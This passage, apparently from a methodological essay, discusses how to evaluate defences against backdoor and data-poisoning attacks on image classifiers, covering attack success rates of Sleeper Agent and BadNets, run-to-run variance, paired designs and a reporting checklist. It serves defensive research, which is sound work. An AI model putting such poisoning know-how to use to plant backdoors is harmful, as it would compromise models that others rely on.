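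In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial examples against four commercial image-recognition services and found that no architecture was always the strongest surrogate. Among ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, greater depth didn't consistently help or hurt. Their experiments are older and didn't involve backdoors, but they give little reason to expect a single ResNet-18 to represent all mismatched surrogates.

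Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences against both simple and adaptive attacks, because a defence that copes with a difficult attack may still fail against an easy one. They found that one defence, Compatibility Clustering, left BadNets, a simple attack, with an average ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

### Variation between runs

With 1,000 triggered images and an ASR of 85%, the sampling error is

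√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. Souri and colleagues report a much larger uncertainty for Sleeper Agent, 85.27% ± 5.90. They don't define the "±" beside this figure. In a similar experiment with random trigger patches, which gave 82.05% ± 5.80, they describe it as the standard error over 24 runs, each with its own random pair of classes.

The 5.90 is almost certainly a standard error too. Souri and colleagues write that the ASR was above 95% in most trials, so more than half of the trials were at least 9.7 points above the mean. The standard deviation must then be at least 9.7 points, so it can't be 5.90. If there were 24 runs here as well, the standard deviation would be 5.90 × √24, or about 29 points. Most runs would have ASRs close to 100%, and a few would have much lower ones.

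Variation this large makes some of the differences in the defence table uncertain. If the runs with and without a defence were independent, the standard error of the fall would be about 12 points for both Spectral Signatures and mixup. The 48-point fall for Spectral Signatures would then be clear evidence of an effect, but mixup, with a fall of 15.5 points, might have had no effect.

The four-cell design needs even more runs because it compares differences. If each cell has a standard error of six points, each fall has a standard error of about 8.5. The defence's effect of 38 points in the matched row would be clear, but the nine points in the mismatched row could not be distinguished from zero. With a standard deviation of 29 points, reducing the standard error of each fall to three points would take about 190 independent runs per cell.

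A paired design should need far fewer runs than an unpaired one. The experimenter uses the same pairs of classes in all four cells, calculates the fall in ASR for each pair, and averages these falls. Much of Sleeper Agent's variation probably comes from the choice of classes, and that variation largely cancels out when the cells being compared use the same classes. Using the same random seeds with and without the defence may help for the same reason.

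Results also vary between runs for attacks that don't use a surrogate, such as BadNets. In the ten repeated BadNets runs by Abad and colleagues, the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. They recommend reporting the mean with its standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For results as skewed as Sleeper Agent's, it would be even better to list the ASR of every run, since a mean of 85% can include a few runs in which the attack almost completely failed.

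Souri and colleagues cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, as evidence that many poisoning methods are also brittle to slight changes in how the victim trains the model. Results for the Label-Consistent attack suggest this too. In their experiments, its success rate was only 2.78% on ResNet-18 with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a strict limit on the trigger's visibility, whereas Huynh and colleagues obtained 65.69% with 5% poisoned.

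This fragility can also make a defence look more effective than it is. If a defence changes the learning rate, batch size or number of epochs, that change alone may weaken the attack. The undefended model should therefore use the same settings as the defended one wherever the defence allows it.

### What to report

A report on a backdoor defence should state:

- The role, architecture and training of every model, including the attacker's surrogate, any surrogate the defender uses, and the target. For a ResNet-18, this includes the version and any changes to its first layers.
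- The ASR and clean accuracy in all four cells, with the number of triggered images and the classes they came from.
- The trigger's ASR on a clean target model, and the clean accuracy of a defended model trained on unpoisoned data.
- The result of a simpler control, such as random removal or ordinary fine-tuning.
- The number of poisoned images, their share of the whole training set, and the limits on the trigger and perturbations during training and testing.
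- The number of independent runs, what changed between them, and whether "±" means a standard deviation or a standard error.
- How the experimenters chose the settings for each defence, and any changes they made when the defaults failed. Xu and colleagues, for example, disclose that they shortened FT-SAM's training on an ImageNet subset because the default reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%.
- The surrogate used for any adaptive attack, and whether it included the defence.
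- The running time with and without the defence, which only about 5% of the papers surveyed by Abad and colleagues report.

Someone reading such a report should check:

- Does the undefended ASR come from the same experiment and the same poisoned images as the defended one? If it comes from another paper, the difference between them doesn't measure the defence's effect.
- Was the undefended ASR high enough for the defence to have something to remove?
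- Is the defended model still accurate enough to use?
- Is the fall in ASR large compared with the variation between complete runs, and not just with the sampling error on one model?
- Does the conclusion fit the surrogate? A test with only a mismatched surrogate leaves open how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows the architecture.
- If the report gives only one row of the four-cell table, does it treat the other as untested? In the results of Xu and colleagues, the two rows differed by as much as 93 points after the same defence.
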